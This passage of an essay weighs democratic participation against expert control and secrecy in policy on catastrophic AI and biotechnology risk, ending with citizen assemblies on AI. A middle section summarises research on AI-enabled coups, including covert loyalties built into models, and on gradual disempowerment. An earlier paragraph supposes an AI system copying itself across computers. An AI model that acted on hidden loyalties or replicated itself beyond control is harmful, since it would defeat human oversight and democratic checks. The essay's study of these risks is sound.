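Cremer and Kemp also warn of a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use a threat to extend their power. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Nuclear weapons led the United States to give one person the power to launch them and to build a vast system of official secrecy. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, after allowing for the size of the disaster. Governments that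 use these powers may be worse at saving lives for other reasons, so the study is weaker evidence than the nuclear history.

Their most important point is that the armies, technology companies and powerful states that create most of the dangerous technologies would also run the surveillance. Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens in deliberative assemblies to approve policies for reducing these risks. They rely partly on the theorem that diverse groups outperform able ones. That theorem has serious limits, but the argument that people who would bear a risk should have a say in it doesn't depend on the theorem.

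Cremer announced the paper on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and funds much of the work on catastrophic AI risk. In the post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), she reported that some senior scholars had tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Several funders replied that they welcomed criticism, and one offered to pay for more of it.

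Some readers objected that the paper misrepresented Bostrom, who discusses surveillance only on the assumption that his hypothesis is true. They had a point, since Cremer and Kemp call extreme policing and surveillance his "preferred solution". Cremer answered that Bostrom had published in a policy journal, included a box of policy implications, and ended a popular essay with advice to people who can influence policing and global governance. She is right that politicians may remember the remedy without the assumption it depends on.

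Another reader complained that Cremer and Kemp ignored future generations, who cannot vote. Future people can't correct the experts who claim to speak for them, either.

### Public error and urgent decisions

In the forum post *Technocracy vs populism* (2021), the pseudonymous writer freedomandutility wrote that effective altruists had come to favour expert decisions without examining the question. The commenter Taymon defended caution about public opinion. In one poll, nearly 70% of Americans wanted "aggressive" action on climate change, but only a third would support an extra $100 a year in tax to pay for it.

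This inconsistency is less serious than it looks, because people may want companies to pay. Taymon also cited William Wilberforce, who led the parliamentary campaign against the British slave trade, as part of an enlightened minority. But about 390,000 people signed petitions against the trade in 1792, roughly as many as could vote in England. The unelected House of Lords then helped delay abolition until 1807.

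Legal scholars had a similar dispute earlier. Sunstein wanted expert agencies, insulated from politics, to correct the public's misplaced fears. In *Fear of democracy* (2006), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues replied that disagreements about risk are often disagreements about values. In *Democratic Decision Making and the Psychology of Risk* (2017), Christiansen and Hallsson examine the difficult case in which the public wants to restrict something that scientists consider safe.

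AI does not fit that case, because the experts disagree. Katja Grace and colleagues published a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in January 2024. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. The public does not seem complacent by comparison. In a 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64% of US adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever.

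Whether a model can help someone make a virus is a technical question poorly suited to a referendum. But experts have no special authority to decide how much risk a country should accept in return for faster medical progress, because that depends on values.

Some decisions are urgent. If a dangerous system were copying itself onto computers around the world, officials would have only hours to respond. Legislators can prepare by deciding in advance who may shut down which machines, for how many days, and who will review the decision afterwards. Debates about whether to build such systems have gone on for years, so urgency is a poor reason to exclude the public from them.

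In the forum debate, freedomandutility suggested that governments should rely more on the public when uncertainty is high, and more on experts when the options differ greatly in value. Catastrophic AI has both features, so the rule doesn't settle which group to rely on. The writer's more useful suggestion was that experts should try to persuade the public instead of lobbying officials.

### Misinformation in a crisis

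Seger and colleagues define epistemic security as a society's ability to avert threats to how it produces, distributes and assesses reliable information. In workshops, researchers from Cambridge, the Alan Turing Institute and a British defence laboratory worked through invented but plausible crises and found several weaknesses that new technology makes worse. People have too little attention for all the information they receive, closed communities reject information that challenges their views, and it is getting harder to judge whether a source deserves trust.

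CSER's *Tackling misinformation during crisis* describes how false claims about cures and face coverings made a united response to Covid-19 harder. In The Star's *The greatest security threat of the post-truth age* (2022), one of the CSER researchers argues that even if people knew how to save the world, a bad enough information system could stop them from doing it.

This claim resembles the older warnings about information chaos but leads to a different conclusion. In a pandemic, a government needs millions of people to choose to stay at home or accept a vaccine, so it cannot solve the problem by excluding them. The proposed remedies include making trustworthy sources easier to recognise, and they do not affect anyone's right to vote. In later work, Demos, a British think tank, also used invented crises to look for weak points in how information reaches the public.

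Describing information chaos as a "security" problem is dangerous because it can turn a problem for teachers and journalists into one for intelligence agencies. Cremer and Kemp list epistemic security among the field's appeals to security. The philosopher Andrew Buzzell (2023) argues in a doctoral thesis that democracies need an ethics for using state power against information threats.

The pandemic also showed why officials should not decide what is true. In February 2020 the US surgeon general told the public to stop buying masks, saying they did not protect ordinary people. By April the government was recommending face coverings. If officials had been able to delete claims about masks that they judged false, in March they could have removed advice that the government adopted weeks later.

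### Recipes, risks and decisions

In Bostrom's story about easily made nuclear bombs, Szilard cannot persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If the government bans nuclear physics, the banned physicists speculate about the reason until someone works it out. Bostrom therefore calls censorship "at best a stopgap".

He also records the democratic objection. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The article's author, Howard Morland, argued that letting a few experts declare topics off-limits protected the people who made the weapons. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, and the magazine published the article.

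A commenter on Cremer's post asked whether people should be free to circulate methods for making bioweapons that could kill everyone. Another replied that such methods are instructions, not arguments. That distinction offers a workable limit to secrecy. Voters can decide whether laboratories should make a virus without knowing how to make it, but they need to know that the danger exists, how large it may be and what the government plans to do.

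Some information falls between the two, because a detailed test result can show an attacker which method works. Companies can give such results to independent examiners and publish only the conclusions. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 takes a similar approach. Large developers must publish their safety plans. They may black out passages to protect public safety or trade secrets, but they must say what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

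Secrecy can also be temporary. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. The fear was exaggerated, but the delay lasted only nine months. OpenAI released larger versions in stages, then the full model after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

Aschenbrenner went much further in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wanted AI companies to guard their models and methods against Chinese spies, and he expected the US government to move the most advanced work into a secure national project. Protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, takes nothing from voters, but a secret project would hide from them the decision to build the most powerful technology in the world. Harry Truman was vice-president for almost three months without learning what the atomic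 bomb project was, and he had to be briefed on it when he became president in April 1945.

### Research that warns against concentrated power

Other AI-safety researchers have argued that secrecy and central control are themselves dangerous. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that anyone who seizes power needs soldiers and officials to cooperate. When right-wing troops occupied Berlin in March 1920, for example, civil servants refused their orders, workers went on strike, and the coup collapsed within days. They argue that AI systems that could do the soldiers' and officials' work would remove this protection.

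The three researchers describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A leader could deploy AI systems loyal only to him, a developer could build in secret loyalties, or a small group could keep the most powerful systems to itself. The researchers recommend that companies train AI to refuse to help with coups, that outsiders audit it for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access to it. Sharing access conflicts with a secret project under one leader.

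*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without anyone plotting to take it. Governments listen to citizens partly because they depend on citizens' taxes, labour and military service. If AI supplied the labour and most of the tax revenue, governments would have less reason to listen, even if elections continued. The paper's suggested remedies include faster and more representative democratic procedures.

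Both works are theoretical, since nobody has yet used AI in this way to take over a state. They are evidence of the field's concerns, and they weaken the charge that it simply distrusts the public, because their aim is for people to keep the power that the older argument for restriction would take away.

### The campaign in 2026

By 2026, many safety advocates were doing what freedomandutility had suggested. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and there was "strong public buy-in". In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, pause advanced development and create a federal AI department.

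The bill's critics object to its breadth. Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) makes this complaint in its title. According to Newsweek (December 2026), Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech. Such language can make emergency powers easier to justify, but he was asking Congress to pass a law, which courts could review and later legislators could repeal. The law would restrict developers, who could still vote and campaign against it.

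Campaigns can appeal to voters without giving them equal influence. Two former members of Congress founded Public First to support AI safeguards. The group planned to raise $50 million for the 2026 elections, and Anthropic gave $20 million to its political arm. An opposing group, Leading the Future, had more than $100 million from technology investors and executives. Both groups had to win over voters, but a few donors supplied most of their money.

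### The proposals against the five conditions

The table separates the proposals that limit participation from those that limit something else.

| Proposal | Whom it limits | Effect on participation |
|---|---|---|
| Constant monitoring of everyone | Everyone | Severe, because nobody could organise in private |
| A world authority or superpower that can overrule states | Voters in every state | Severe, because national votes would count for less |
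| A secret national AI project | The public and most legislators | High, because voters could not judge the decision |
| Secrecy about how large a risk is | The public | High, because voters would lack basic facts |
| Secrecy about recipes and model weights | Researchers and users | Low |
| Help in recognising reliable sources | Hardly anyone | None, if officials do not decide what is true |
| A ban on the most powerful AI | Developers and their customers | None |

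Constant monitoring fails the test at present. Nobody has shown that a black ball exists, and the system would work only if almost every country joined. Governments have milder options, such as making companies screen orders for dangerous DNA. The people running the system could use it to watch their opponents, and if nobody ever invented a defence against the weapon, the monitoring would never end.

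If someone had already destroyed a city with a bomb made from household materials, the evidence of harm would be overwhelming and milder options might fail. The case for monitoring would then be strong, and people would argue instead about who controls it. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can use the monitoring system. That would help only as long as the government could not replace those bodies.

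A world authority has some of the same faults, but governments can get part of its benefit with much smaller drawbacks. International inspectors already check nuclear material under treaties that national governments sign. Inspectors could check the largest data centres in the same way, without any power over how people vote.

The argument for a secret national project rests on a more plausible harm, that a hostile state could build dangerous AI first. The project fails because those making the decisions would not be independent. The officials in charge would gain unmatched power, and nobody outside could challenge them. Keeping the technical details secret from the public while letting a committee of legislators from every party see everything would meet part of this objection. So would a public law that sets the project's purpose, limits and end date.

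Secrecy about the size of a risk fails the first condition, because people cannot check evidence they aren't allowed to see. Secrecy about recipes and model weights is much easier to justify, because the harm is specific, the measure addresses it, and a court or an examiner with clearance can review what the company or government withheld. This secrecy should end when the information becomes public anyway, as it did in the hydrogen bomb case.

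### Asking the public

Cremer and Kemp wanted citizens to deliberate about these risks, and several groups have tried this with questions about AI. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to write and vote on rules for a chatbot. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. About half of the ideas in the resulting rules matched those in Anthropic's own rules. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. A model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias in tests than one trained on the company's, and did as well in language and mathematics.

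The same year, Meta and Stanford University brought together 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss chatbots. After reading briefing material and questioning experts, most accepted chatbots that behave like humans, as long as users know they are talking to a chatbot. But Meta chose the subject and did not ask whether anyone should build much more powerful systems.

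In March 2024, when scammers were using deepfakes of famous people in online advertisements, Taiwan's government texted 200,000 randomly chosen numbers and selected 447 people to represent the population. They met in small groups by video and proposed that platforms verify who pays for advertisements and share liability for the losses. That July the legislature passed a law requiring large platforms to verify their advertisers. These citizens agreed on a remedy that restricted platforms and advertisers while they faced a flood of convincing fakes, the problem that is supposed to make the public unfit to decide.

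A discussion of fraud among a few hundred people cannot show that an assembly would judge extinction risks well. Critics in the effective altruism debate predicted that a representative assembly would cut spending on AI safety and engineered pandemics. Others replied that nobody had tested this prediction, and that disagreement with current spending would not prove the assembly wrong. Organisers could run a cheap trial by giving the same briefing to several randomly chosen groups and a panel of specialists, then comparing their decisions and reasons.

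Such panels work best when someone has to act on the result. Taiwan's proposals became part of a law within months. Anthropic's exercise had less effect because the company decided for itself what to adopt. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, it reported adding one principle from the public's list, on respect for disability rights.
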